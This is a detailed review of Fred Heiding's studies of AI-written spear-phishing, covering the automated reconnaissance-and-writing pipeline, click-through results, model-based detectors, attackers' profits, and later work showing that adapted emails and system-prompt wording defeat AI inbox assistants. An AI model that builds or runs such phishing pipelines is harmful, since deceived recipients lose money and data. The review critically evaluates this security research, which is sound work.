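# Fred Heiding's studies of AI-written phishing emails

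## Fred Heiding and the questions behind his phishing studies

Fred Heiding is a computer security researcher best known for a series of experiments with phishing emails. Phishing means sending a deceptive message to make someone click a link, reveal information or pay money. Heiding and his colleagues send such emails to volunteers and count how many click the link. Human experts write some of the emails and language models write others. Language models are AI systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude, that interpret and produce text. The links are harmless and lead to a survey. The volunteers had agreed to join a study and to receive "targeted marketing emails", but they learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing, because a warning would have made them more cautious.

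The main measure is the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click a link in the email. In the first experiment, in 2023, emails written by GPT-4 alone did worse than those written by people following expert rules. In the second, in 2024, fully automated emails did as well as the experts' emails. Heiding's group also asks whether the same models can recognise phishing, and how much more an attacker earns by automating the work.

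### Career and co-authors

In June 2019, before his phishing studies, Heiding began a doctorate at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, in a project on the security of electric power systems. In *Securing critical infrastructure*, SweGRIDS names the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät as the project's sponsor and describes the method as threat modelling and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its faults. Much of the hands-on work was on household electronics, including door locks, garage doors and a robot vacuum cleaner. In early 2022 he drew press attention for hacking the King of Sweden and Sweden's European Commissioner.

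That same year he moved to Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences as a research fellow, while still a doctoral student at KTH. He therefore lists both institutions in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the paper he wrote with Schneier and other colleagues for his August 2023 talk at the security conference Black Hat. According to KTH's profile *Fredrik Heiding*, he also presented the work that year at Defcon, a large hacker gathering.

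Heiding defended his thesis, *Mitigating AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks on Hardware, Software, and System Users* (Heiding, 2024), in Stockholm on 10 October 2024. It covers phishing alongside other ways an attacker might use a language model. One of its four papers examines 31 automated attacks on connected home devices. The models made those attacks cheaper but did not significantly increase their damage or the number of targets an attacker could reach, though Heiding expected later models to change that. The phishing paper's result was more worrying, because a person working with a model kept a high success rate while spending much less time and money. On the 2024 evidence, language models helped attackers more with deceiving people than with attacking devices.

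He moved from Harvard's engineering school to the Harvard Kennedy School, which teaches public policy. The Belfer Center's page *Fred Heiding* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow in its programme on defence, emerging technology and strategy, and mentions briefings to House and Senate staff on AI-powered cyberattacks. He still held a Kennedy School fellowship in May 2026, when the Center for Humane Technology invited him onto its podcast to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He has since left the school. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) profile *Dr Fred Heiding* lists him, as of December 2026, as executive director of Menlo Park Intelligence and a researcher at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

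Two co-authors, Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath, took part in both experiments. Schneier, a cryptographer at the Kennedy School, has written about security and public policy for decades. Vishwanath contributed expertise in psychology. He calls himself a cognitive behavioural scientist in an interview with KBI.Media, and he spent about twenty years as an academic studying how people use technology before moving to Avant Research Group, a consultancy in Buffalo, New York. Simon Lermen and Andrew Kao joined for the second experiment. Lermen, an independent researcher, had studied how well models' safeguards hold up when the models act as agents, using tools such as a web browser. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Kao is an economist, and the second study includes a long analysis of attackers' profits.

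### Phishing, spear phishing and the price of tailoring

Ordinary phishing sends the same email to many people. It costs almost nothing per recipient, and most recipients ignore it. Often the grammar is poor, or the message concerns a bank the reader does not use. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person or small group and is much more likely to work. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, gives the example of the 2014 attack on Sony, in which hackers linked to the North Korean government targeted the company's executives and caused an estimated $70 million to $100 million in damage.

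Phishing is common and growing, though the statistics are imprecise. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) cite FBI figures showing that reported cases rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They call this an increase of over 200%, but it is about 160%. The FBI figures also include only the cases that victims chose to report.

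Heiding's group distinguishes three levels of tailoring in phishing emails. The least tailored emails, such as one offering a gift card for a shop the recipient may never have visited, use almost no information about the recipient. Semi-personalized emails use a fact or two, such as where the recipient works or what they study. Hyper-personalized emails refer to the recipient's current projects, particular interests and collaborators.

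Each step up takes the attacker more work. Someone has to do reconnaissance, collecting public information about the target, and then write a message that fits, in the target's own language and with some sense of what persuades people. Until recently, attackers had to choose between an email that took little effort and a good one.

Hazell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how this choice shaped the pattern of attacks. If every target takes effort, the attacker must be selective, and because wealth and power are very unevenly distributed, the effort goes to the few people at the top. Suppose, for illustration, that a tailored email takes $30 worth of skilled work and one recipient in a hundred ends up paying. The attacker spends $3,000 for each success and breaks even only with victims who can lose that much. If the email costs one cent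 instead, the attacker spends one dollar for each success, and nearly everyone with a bank account becomes worth a tailored email.

One cent per email is plausible. Hazell estimated that an attacker using the 2023 version of Claude could produce 1,000 spear-phishing emails for $10 in under two hours. To demonstrate, Hazell used OpenAI's models to write a separate message for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament, based on their public biographies. Newer models used this material better. GPT-3 produced a vague note about a report on the economy, whereas GPT-4 mentioned one member's trade-union family and career in Europe. Hazell conceded that parts of the emails read as exaggerated or contrived.

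Hazell rightly sent none of the emails, so the study shows that tailored text had become cheap but not whether it works. A reader who knows an email is a sample may judge it differently from someone who finds it in their inbox. If recipients could sense something false in machine-written messages, the low price would matter much less. Most of the early literature had the same gap. When Heiding's group surveyed it for the 2023 paper, they found studies that had generated phishing emails with various models but none that had sent them to people.

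There were partial exceptions. Hazell describes SNAP_R, an older system that wrote phishing posts for Twitter. In a small experiment, it worked six times faster than a human and had a similar click rate, but it took considerable expertise to build and could write only basic tweets. By the time Heiding, Schneier and colleagues published *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), they could also cite a test by IBM's security team X-Force in which human phishers did slightly better than GPT.

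There was even less evidence from actual crime. Hazell cites the security company Darktrace, which saw novel social-engineering attacks on its customers rise by 135% between January and February 2023 and attributed the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Social engineering, which includes phishing, means manipulating people rather than machines to get into a system. The timing fits Darktrace's explanation, but a rise over one month cannot show who or what wrote the messages.

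Attackers also have to gather information about their targets before writing the emails. In their first experiment, Heiding and his colleagues collected this information by giving the volunteers a questionnaire, which no real attacker can do. In the 2024 article, they said they hoped to automate the information gathering next, and predicted that spear phishing would then cost about as much as ordinary phishing. They tried to automate it in their second experiment.

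### The V-Triad

To compare a model with human experts, the researchers had to define what an expert does. They took their definition largely from Vishwanath's book *The Weakest Link* (MIT Press, 2022), which contains the V-Triad, a set of rules for what makes a deceptive email work, based on real phishing emails and other deceptive content. The subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Large Language Models vs. Smaller Human Models", refers to the V-Triad as the smaller model because a person built it from a narrow body of examples.

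Behind the rules is a theory about suspicion. People do not analyse each message they receive. They rely on habits and quick visual cues, and on what Vishwanath calls cyber risk beliefs, their ideas of what is dangerous online, which may be more or less accurate. An email that fits those beliefs gives them no reason to stop and think. The three parts of the V-Triad describe ways in which a message can fit:

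- Credibility is whether the message looks legitimate to the person reading it. A delivery notice in a courier's usual colours looks right, and one that misspells the courier's name does not.
- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive it. Heiding and his colleagues give the example of an email with a link to next semester's timetable. Students at the university in question may well be expecting it. Students elsewhere will not be, however authentic it looks.
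- Customizability is whether an email or website behaves as the reader expects when they interact with it. A login page that asks for the usual confirmation code, at the usual moment, feels normal.

The experiments do not test these equally. They mostly measure whether a message looks right and seems relevant. Heiding and colleagues note that customizability matters more for websites than for emails. A click-through rate does not measure what people do after they click.

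The terms have also changed between papers. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) call the three parts visibility, vulnerability and volatility, though they still judge their own emails by credibility and relevance.

Alongside the V-Triad, the group uses the psychologist Robert Cialdini's better-known six principles of influence, which are reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. An invitation from an eminent professor to take one of the last few places uses authority and scarcity.

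The researchers also used these rules to instruct the AI. In 2023, one group of volunteers received emails that GPT-4 had written under instructions based on the V-Triad, and in 2024 the researchers included both the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles in the instructions for their automated system. "Fully automated" therefore means that no person wrote or edited the individual emails. The instructions still came from people who knew a good deal about persuasion, and a criminal without that knowledge might get weaker results from the same model.

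### The publications

The Black Hat paper, the preprint from the same month and the IEEE Access article all report the same experiment with 112 volunteers. The papers from November 2024 and February 2026 both report another experiment, with 101 volunteers. Matching results in papers about the same experiment therefore do not count as replication.

- August 2023: Heiding presents the first experiment at Black Hat. A preprint, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), adds Peter S. Park of MIT as an author and a first analysis of costs.
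- 2024: the journal IEEE Access publishes the reviewed version of that study.
- May 2024: Harvard Business Review runs an article for managers, "AI Will Increase the Quantity — and Quality — of Phishing Scams".
- November 2024: the preprint on fully automated spear phishing reports the second experiment.
- 2025: a further study turns to older people as targets. Heiding raised money for research on AI scams against seniors through Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects.
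- February 2026: the second experiment appears in the journal Expert Systems with Applications, with Claudio Mayrink Verdun of Harvard's engineering school as an additional author. The AI models in it are still those of 2024, chiefly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

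## Experiments that sent phishing emails to people

In both of Heiding's experiments, the researchers recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 reward, and randomly divided them into four groups that received different emails. One was a control group, which received an ordinary phishing email. Afterwards, the researchers asked people why they had or had not clicked.

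### The 2023 experiment

The 112 volunteers filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, the brands they bought, the newsletters they received and the emails they liked, but their answers had little in common. To keep the groups comparable, Heiding and colleagues offered everyone a Starbucks gift card. They chose Starbucks because some volunteers had named it and new branches had recently opened nearby.

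The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. GPT-4 wrote the second group's email. The researchers wrote the third group's email, following the V-Triad. For the fourth group, they used the V-Triad to guide GPT-4 and tried several versions until they were satisfied.

| Email | Clicked, among everyone | Clicked, among active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% |
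| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

There are two rates because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up email and claimed their reward. The researchers suspected that the others rarely checked their email, so they also calculated a rate without them. This second rate is probably too high. Anyone who clicked counted as active, while anyone who did not click had to answer a later survey to count. The correction therefore removes only people who did not click, including any who read the email, distrusted it and ignored the survey.

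The choice of rate matters most for the fourth group, whose emails were made with GPT-4 and the V-Triad. Among active participants, these emails did slightly better than those made with the V-Triad alone, and the researchers concluded that a person working with a model could match or beat an expert. Among all participants, they did much worse, at 43% against 69%. The two rates imply that only about 53% of the fourth group was active, compared with 87% of the V-Triad group. With about 28 people in each group, a few who never opened their email could change the ranking.

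A more basic problem is that each group received only one email. The V-Triad email had a logo, a button for claiming the gift card, and the names of the recipient and their university. GPT-4's own email had no logo and did not name the university. The researchers say a small change to their request would have fixed this. The gap between 30% and 69% may be due as much to the logo as to who wrote the text. Comparing the four methods would require many emails from each.

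Other features of the design affected all four groups, so they matter more for the absolute rates than for the ranking of the groups. People who did not click received the same email again three days later. Every email had a footer saying it came from a research study and not from Starbucks, though only one participant mentioned noticing it. The volunteers were already expecting a gift card from the study, which may have made another gift card seem less strange.

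Participants' explanations often contradicted each other. Some clicked because they wanted the gift card, while others were suspicious of a company giving something away. Eight people found the sender's address odd because the email came from a private Gmail account under a Starbucks name.

### The 2024 experiment

For the second experiment, the researchers built a tool that researched the recipients and wrote the emails. The 101 volunteers had given their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. Starting from these details, GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five pages about each person, and compiled a profile of their interests, projects and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email, following long instructions the researchers had refined through repeated testing. Each email contained its own link, so that a server could record who clicked.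 In the example Heiding and colleagues print, the supposed sender mentions the recipient's recent paper, proposes a collaboration on a related topic and gives a deadline.

One group received these emails exactly as the tool produced them. A second group received human-in-the-loop emails, meaning AI-written emails that two of the authors checked and could correct. A third group received an email written by human experts, and the control group received an adapted spam message.

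| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts and intervals in the table were calculated from the percentages that Heiding and colleagues published. Each interval is the range of true click-through rates reasonably compatible with the result.

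The researchers graded 88% of the reconnaissance profiles as accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described someone else. The researchers acknowledge that the sign-up details helped by making it easy to identify people with common names. An attacker could get similar details from a university's staff pages, but not from a list of names alone.

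The tool also saved time. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. Checking and correcting the tool's work took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds, or 92% less. Without checking, an email cost about four cents in model fees. The checks seem to have added little. The reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three quarters of those changes affected only one or a few words, and 14 people clicked in each of the two AI groups.

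About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% for the expert email and zero for the control email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, whose address belonged to a domain the researchers had bought. These percentages are rough because the researchers sorted the answers into categories by discussion, without having several people classify them independently, and because some participants answered about a week after receiving the email.

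### The comparison with human experts

Heiding and his colleagues conclude that fully automated emails perform "on par with human experts". The two rates are almost identical, but they come from groups of 26 and 24 people. The true rate for the automated emails could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts' rate. The researchers sized the study to detect large differences, so it would usually miss a moderate one.

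The comparison with human experts is also limited. Heiding and colleagues, who know the subject, acted as the experts, but they wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. It invited students from any discipline to apply for research assistant positions, so it suited almost everyone. The automated emails were tailored to each recipient, but no group received emails that a person had researched and written individually, which is what spear phishing by an expert usually involves. The result could equally mean that individual research gained nothing over one well-chosen invitation. Heiding and colleagues expect such an invitation to do worse with a more varied audience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

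A mistake in the expert emails further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24, the link covered the last 25 words of the message as well as the intended phrase. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version (38%). The difference could be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that the large link attracted attention, or that an obvious mistake made the sender seem human. If the mistake did increase clicks, the expert email as designed would have had a click rate below 54%, and the automated emails may have been better than it, but 13 people are too few to tell.

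The advantage over the control email is much too large to be due to chance, but the control email was a weak comparison. It advertised a research workshop costing $320, whereas the expert email offered a position and the printed AI example offered a collaboration. In the version Heiding and colleagues print, the workshop began on 1 February 2024 and the early discount ended in January, while the expert and AI examples have deadlines in November 2024. If the volunteers received that version, the workshop had ended months earlier. So the gap between 12% and 54% reflects the price, and perhaps the dates, as well as the tailoring.

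The 54% is also hard to apply to other people. These volunteers had agreed to receive emails, and many were students or researchers who might welcome an offer of research work. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, in which case the rate among people who read it was higher.

### Progress between 2023 and 2024

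Heiding and colleagues presented the 2024 result as evidence that the models had improved significantly since the first experiment. They also extended a straight line through the results to predict that AI would soon overtake human experts.

Counting all participants, the AI's rate rose from 30% to 54%, while the experts' rate fell from 69% to 54%. The experts presumably did not get worse at phishing in a year, so their drop may reflect differences between the studies. The offer changed from a gift card to research work, the sender changed, and the researchers describe no second mailing in 2024. These differences could also have affected the AI's rate.

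The AI's instructions also changed, from a short request in 2023 to long instructions based on the expert rules. The closest match from 2023 is therefore GPT-4 with the V-Triad, at 43–81%, and the 2024 result falls within that range. Automation improved more clearly, since the 2024 tool found the background information and wrote a usable email without help.

The researchers also measure progress by their own ratings of the emails. In 2024, they judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes and another 25% needed only small changes to the wording. For 2023, they report that 25% needed no changes, 50% fell short on either credibility or relevance, and 25% fell short on both. The 2023 figures seem to come from just four emails, the number that GPT-4 wrote on its own for the first study, while the 2024 figures are consistent with 51 emails. The newer emails may well be better, but four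 emails are too few for a reliable comparison.

In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues wrongly compare the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with a figure of 25% from 2023. The 25% is a rating of the email text, and the tool's reconnaissance had no counterpart in 2023.

### A larger test on university staff

Much larger experiments with AI-written phishing exist, but most sent the same text to many people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026) tested personalized emails in a study of 7,741 employees at TU Braunschweig, a German university.

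The test was part of the university's mandatory phishing training, so employees could not opt out. The administration and the staff council had approved the training. A week before the emails began, employees received a message saying that the training was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could face consequences for clicking.

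Their system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, took the first five results and used small language models, running on the researchers' own hardware, to write a profile. The models then chose a suitable sender from a prepared list and wrote the email. The search found information about 4,010 employees, and the remaining 3,731 could receive only generic emails.

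A generic password-reset email written by people had a click-through rate of 4.1%, and a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o had a rate of 3.7%. The AI-personalized emails, which cost about $0.03 each, reached 10.0%, which is 2.4 times the rate for the password-reset email and 2.7 times the rate for the survey invitation. Czybik and colleagues also report an increase of 2.74 times, but that figure matches the rate for all personalized emails, including some written by a person.

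Even 2.4 is probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no information online, who clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic emails to some employees who had public information, and 32 of the 547 delivered led to a click (5.9%). Of the 3,177 personalized emails delivered, 330 did (10.4%; the published 10.0% is a share of emails sent). Among comparable people, personalization therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, still a substantial gain for three cents.

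The study also includes the comparison that Heiding's 2024 experiment lacked. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The researcher used the same number of web pages and the same list of senders as the AI. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 clicked, a rate of 24.2%, which was more than twice the rate for the AI's emails.

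In this study, seven minutes of human attention still gave a considerable advantage over an inexpensive automated system. This is evidence against a general claim that AI matches experts, but it does not settle whether stronger models do. Czybik and colleagues chose models that an attacker could run privately, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial. The human result also depends on one skilled writer.

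The absolute rates differ greatly, at 10% in Braunschweig and 54% in Heiding's experiment. The studies used different models, and the German employees had regular training and had just received a warning, while Heiding's volunteers had signed up for emails. Real targets are usually in neither situation. The warning probably lowered the Braunschweig rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, but this can't have made much difference, because its filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails sent through them. The costs were much closer, at three and four cents per email.

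More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Employees with short profiles clicked 12.7% of the time and those with medium-length profiles 12.1%, but those with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time. Czybik and colleagues found that with long profiles, the models paraphrased more and stuck less closely to the facts about the person, which made the personalization vaguer. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, though they were only slightly less likely than others to click on the generic emails.

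Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah have studied how people judge such details. In a pilot study, 25 people ranked text messages tailored to them and usually found those written by GPT-4 more convincing than those written by humans. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study in which 180 working adults in the United States rated AI-written phishing emails. Details that matched a person's role and routines made an email more credible, while wrong or vague details made it more suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, so the ratings measure what people find convincing, not how often they would click. Still, the results support the explanation that vague personalization weakened the Braunschweig emails.

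## Tests of language models as detectors, and estimates of attackers' profits

Alongside both experiments, Heiding's group tested whether language models that can write convincing phishing emails can also recognise them. They measured the share of phishing emails that a model flagged as suspicious (the detection rate) and counted the legitimate emails that it flagged by mistake (false positives).

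### Four chatbots and 20 emails

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues gave 20 emails to ChatGPT (running GPT-4), Claude, Google's Bard and ChatLLaMA, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 2. Sixteen were phishing emails, four of each type used in the experiment, and four were real marketing emails from the researchers' inboxes. The researchers asked each chatbot what each email was for and how likely it was to be suspicious.

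The chatbots did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intent. Claude, the best of the four chatbots, recognised only one of the four emails written by GPT-4 when asked about intent, but flagged all four when asked about suspicion, and 15 of the 16 phishing emails overall. The researchers compare this to people, who look harder at a message once someone asks whether anything is wrong with it.

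Four emails of each type are too few to rank the chatbots, and some of the answers were unstable. When the researchers repeated a question to Bard, its estimate tended to rise by 10–20% each time, until it rated even harmless emails as certainly suspicious. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) report in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that the same email could score from 40% to 80%.

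The researchers also say that the models sometimes outperformed people at detecting phishing, but they counted everyone who did not click as having detected it. That would include anyone who never opened the email, so the count overstates how well people detect phishing.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 381 emails

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues first tried five models on 20 emails and then tested the two most promising on 381. The models rated how suspicious each email was from 0 to 100, based on its sender, subject and text. Emails that scored 50 or more counted as flagged.

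| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails. All ten that it missed were ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to detect. Some of these emails date from 2007 and may have been in Claude's training data. If Claude had relied on memory, it should have done best on them, so memory probably does not explain its high score.

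GPT-4o could barely tell the AI-written emails sent to volunteers from legitimate ones, and it caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails overall. In 2024, language models varied widely in how well they detected phishing.

The rate at which Claude wrongly flags legitimate emails is much less certain than its detection rate. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still classify all 18 in a sample correctly about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flags 5% would do so about 40% of the time.

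Even a 5% false-positive rate would be a serious problem, because most email is legitimate. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing. A filter with Claude's detection rate would catch about 97 of those, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 legitimate emails, so about five out of six alerts would be false.

The phishing emails also varied little. The researchers' own tool produced 301 of the 363 from the same set of instructions, so the test mostly measures how well Claude recognises one style. Claude often mentioned the sender when it explained its suspicions, and its score may depend on the sender as much as on the text. A harder test would include genuine invitations from strangers to collaborate on research, since these look much like the tool's emails.

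Heiding and colleagues conclude that asking a model whether an email is suspicious improves detection without adding false positives. That was true of Claude, but they report that Mistral, one of the five models in the smaller test, produced many false positives when asked this way.

### Newer models as detectors

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested models on a more realistic mix of 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged four of the legitimate emails, GPT-4o flagged 17 and Grok-3 flagged 41. Even if Grok-3 caught all nine phishing emails, more than four in five of its alerts were false. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%.

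The effect of wording that Heiding's group noticed in 2023 can be very large. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of standing instructions. The small model GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions stressed security, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. The best overall result was a detection rate of 93.7% with a false positive rate of 3.8%. However, when instructions directed models to a single clue, the detection rate fell by up to half on phishing emails that looked legitimate by that clue.

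In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six recent models as assistants that manage an inbox. All six safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then used each model's responses to develop emails that exploited its weaknesses. GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus missed many of these emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did fairly well. Heiding's group tested Claude only on emails that had not been adapted to it, so the 97.25% detection rate they found may be too high for attackers who adapt their emails.

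### The 2023 cost estimate and the advice to managers

In the Harvard Business Review article, Heiding and colleagues tell managers that phishing will get worse because it will cost attackers less. They divide phishing into five phases: collecting targets, collecting information about them, writing the emails, sending them, and checking the results to improve the next round. They say language models can automate all five and reduce costs by "more than 95%" with equal or better success.

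The article does not show this calculation, but a simple estimate from the first study gives a similar figure. Heiding and colleagues valued an attacker's time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage in January 2024, and calculated how much each click must earn for an attack on 112 people to break even. For spear phishing by hand, they assumed 590 minutes of work and a click-through rate of 66%, which gives $4.60 per click. For a fully automated attack, they assumed 15 minutes and the same click-through rate, which gives $0.12, or 97% less.

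They had not yet built the automated system when they made this estimate, so they assumed both its speed and its success rate. The 590 minutes came from the time volunteers spent filling in the questionnaire, which stood in for the time an attacker would spend on research. The estimate is a reasonable illustration of why automation matters, but not a measured saving.

The article's main success rate is also misleading. The article reports that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated phishing", but in its results the rate was 37% for emails GPT-4 wrote alone and 62% for emails that also involved human experts. The 60% seems to refer to the second group.

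The article recommends that each organisation decide how much protection to buy by assessing its threat level, weighing costs against benefits, and comparing its current practice with four levels of preparedness. The lowest level has no training and nobody in charge. The highest has monthly training with an employee satisfaction rate above 85%, a well-rehearsed plan for responding to attacks, and an experienced manager. The authors sensibly allow that the right amount of extra spending may be zero. But they give no example of the cost-benefit calculation, so a manager would still have to find out how likely an attack is to succeed and what it would cost.

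More training, or training that employees like, is also unlikely to give much protection. Litvak cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. By 2026, Heiding and colleagues had themselves written that training was unlikely to be sufficient.

The article predicted a sharp rise in the amount of phishing, but the evidence so far is mixed. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) cites 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI in 2025, well below the roughly 300,000 that Heiding's group cites for 2023. It also cites an industry count of just over a million attacks in the first quarter of 2025, the highest quarterly total since late 2023. Complaints could fall while attacks rise, especially if victims do not recognise better emails as phishing, but neither figure shows the predicted surge.

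### The 2024 profit model

For the second study, Heiding and colleagues replaced the simple estimate with a model of an attacker's profit:

Profit per email = (payoff × click probability × q) − (hourly wage × hours spent) − other costs

The conversion rate, q, is the probability that a click leads to money for the attacker. The payoff is $136 per successful attack, an average from industry estimates. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job, so a negative profit means phishing pays less than that job.

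For the fully automated emails, with q at 2.35%, the expected revenue is $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72 per email. The researchers subtract $0.05 for computing and internet domains, and $0.58 for one minute of the attacker's time. That leaves $1.09 per email, or about $66 an hour. An expert's email brings in almost the same revenue, $1.73, but the researchers count 30 minutes of work for it, worth $17.28. The expert is therefore $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job.

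The results depend strongly on q and on the wage. The researchers used the American average and a global average of $2.25 an hour:

| q | Expert, US wage | Automated, US wage | Expert, global wage | Automated, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| 2.35% | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| 7.9% | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $9.4 | $341.9 |

Nobody has measured q for phishing, so the researchers used three values from marketing, the shares of visits that lead to a sale in the worst, median and best industries. They acknowledge that q could be higher or lower for phishing, since someone who has been deceived into clicking may be easier to deceive again, or may notice the fraud after clicking. They also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, which probably makes all their profit estimates too high.

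The comparison with experts has a bigger problem. Thirty minutes would be reasonable for an email researched and written for one person, but the researchers wrote the expert email once and sent it to 24 people. Dividing the half-hour among all 24 puts the expert's earnings about $48 an hour above the American wage, instead of $31 below it. With 30 recipients and the same click-through rate, the expert would earn more than the automated attacker.

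Automation has a clearer advantage when the expert must tailor each message. The senior researcher in the Braunschweig study did this, spending seven minutes per email and getting a click-through rate of 24%, compared with the AI's 10%. With these figures in the model and q at 2.35%, the researcher earns $28 an hour less than the American wage, and the automated attacker earns $18 less. Compared with the global wage, the researcher earns about $4 an hour more and the automated attacker about $14 more. Automation still does better because it saves so much time, but the profits are far smaller than in Heiding's table.

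The researchers estimate that an attacker would also need 260 hours to build the tool, which comes to $16,120 at $62 an hour. At the global wage, a campaign recovers this cost after 2,832 emails with the highest value of q, 9,878 with the middle value and 45,860 with the lowest.

They also say that automated phishing becomes more profitable than expert phishing at around 5,000 targets, whatever the value of q, but their own figures give about 16,000. The lower number seems to be left over from the 2024 preprint, in which Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. That wage makes the expert's half-hour more expensive and puts the crossover at roughly 6,000.

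The headline claim that AI makes phishing "up to 50 times" more profitable probably has the same origin. The preprint gives hourly profits of $338.6 for the automated attacker and $6.1 for the expert at the highest q, a ratio of about 55. The journal's revised table gives $341.9 and $9.4, a ratio of about 36. These ratios are very sensitive to the assumptions because the expert's profit is close to zero. The ratio is about 82 at the middle q, while spreading the expert's half-hour over 24 recipients reduces the ratio at the highest q to 1.2.

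### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Heiding's group has consistently argued that AI favours attackers, though less strongly over time. In the Harvard Business Review article, they say that AI gives attackers an "asymmetrical advantage" because nobody can update a human brain like software. In the preprint, they write that language models raise attackers' incentives "far more than they benefit defenders". In the journal version, they say only that attackers may have the advantage in the near term. Attackers can profit immediately, while organisations need new systems, new policies and their users' trust before they can deploy a detector.

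The journal version also estimates what share of email must be phishing for the losses prevented by screening to cover its cost. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. With the lowest q, the required share for Claude is 1.12%, close to their estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing.

The Claude figure holds only if recipients click every phishing email. At the automated emails' 54% click-through rate, the threshold rises to 2.1%, and at the control email's 12% it rises to nearly 10%. With the middle q, the thresholds are about 0.5% and 2.5%, so screening would be worth its cost against good spear phishing but not against ordinary phishing. The calculation also combines 2025 prices with detection rates from the 2024 tests of older models.

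It also leaves out the cost of false positives. If someone paid the American wage spends a minute checking each one, a false-positive rate of 5% adds about $29 per 1,000 emails, three times the cost of screening them with Claude. But a company may lose much more than the $136 the attacker gains, which would make screening more worthwhile.

If 1% of email is phishing, a defender has to screen 100 emails to find one attack, which costs $0.34 to $0.89, while the attacker pays five cents to send it. But good detection reduces the attacker's revenue. If everyone had a filter that stopped 97.25% of phishing emails, the automated attacker's expected revenue at the middle q would fall from $1.72 per email to less than the five cents it costs to send one.

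*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) contains a separate economic model of attack and defence, in which AI also favours attackers. But the model assumes that AI will make each dollar spent on an attack more effective, perhaps until some defenders give up, so the agreement adds little evidence.

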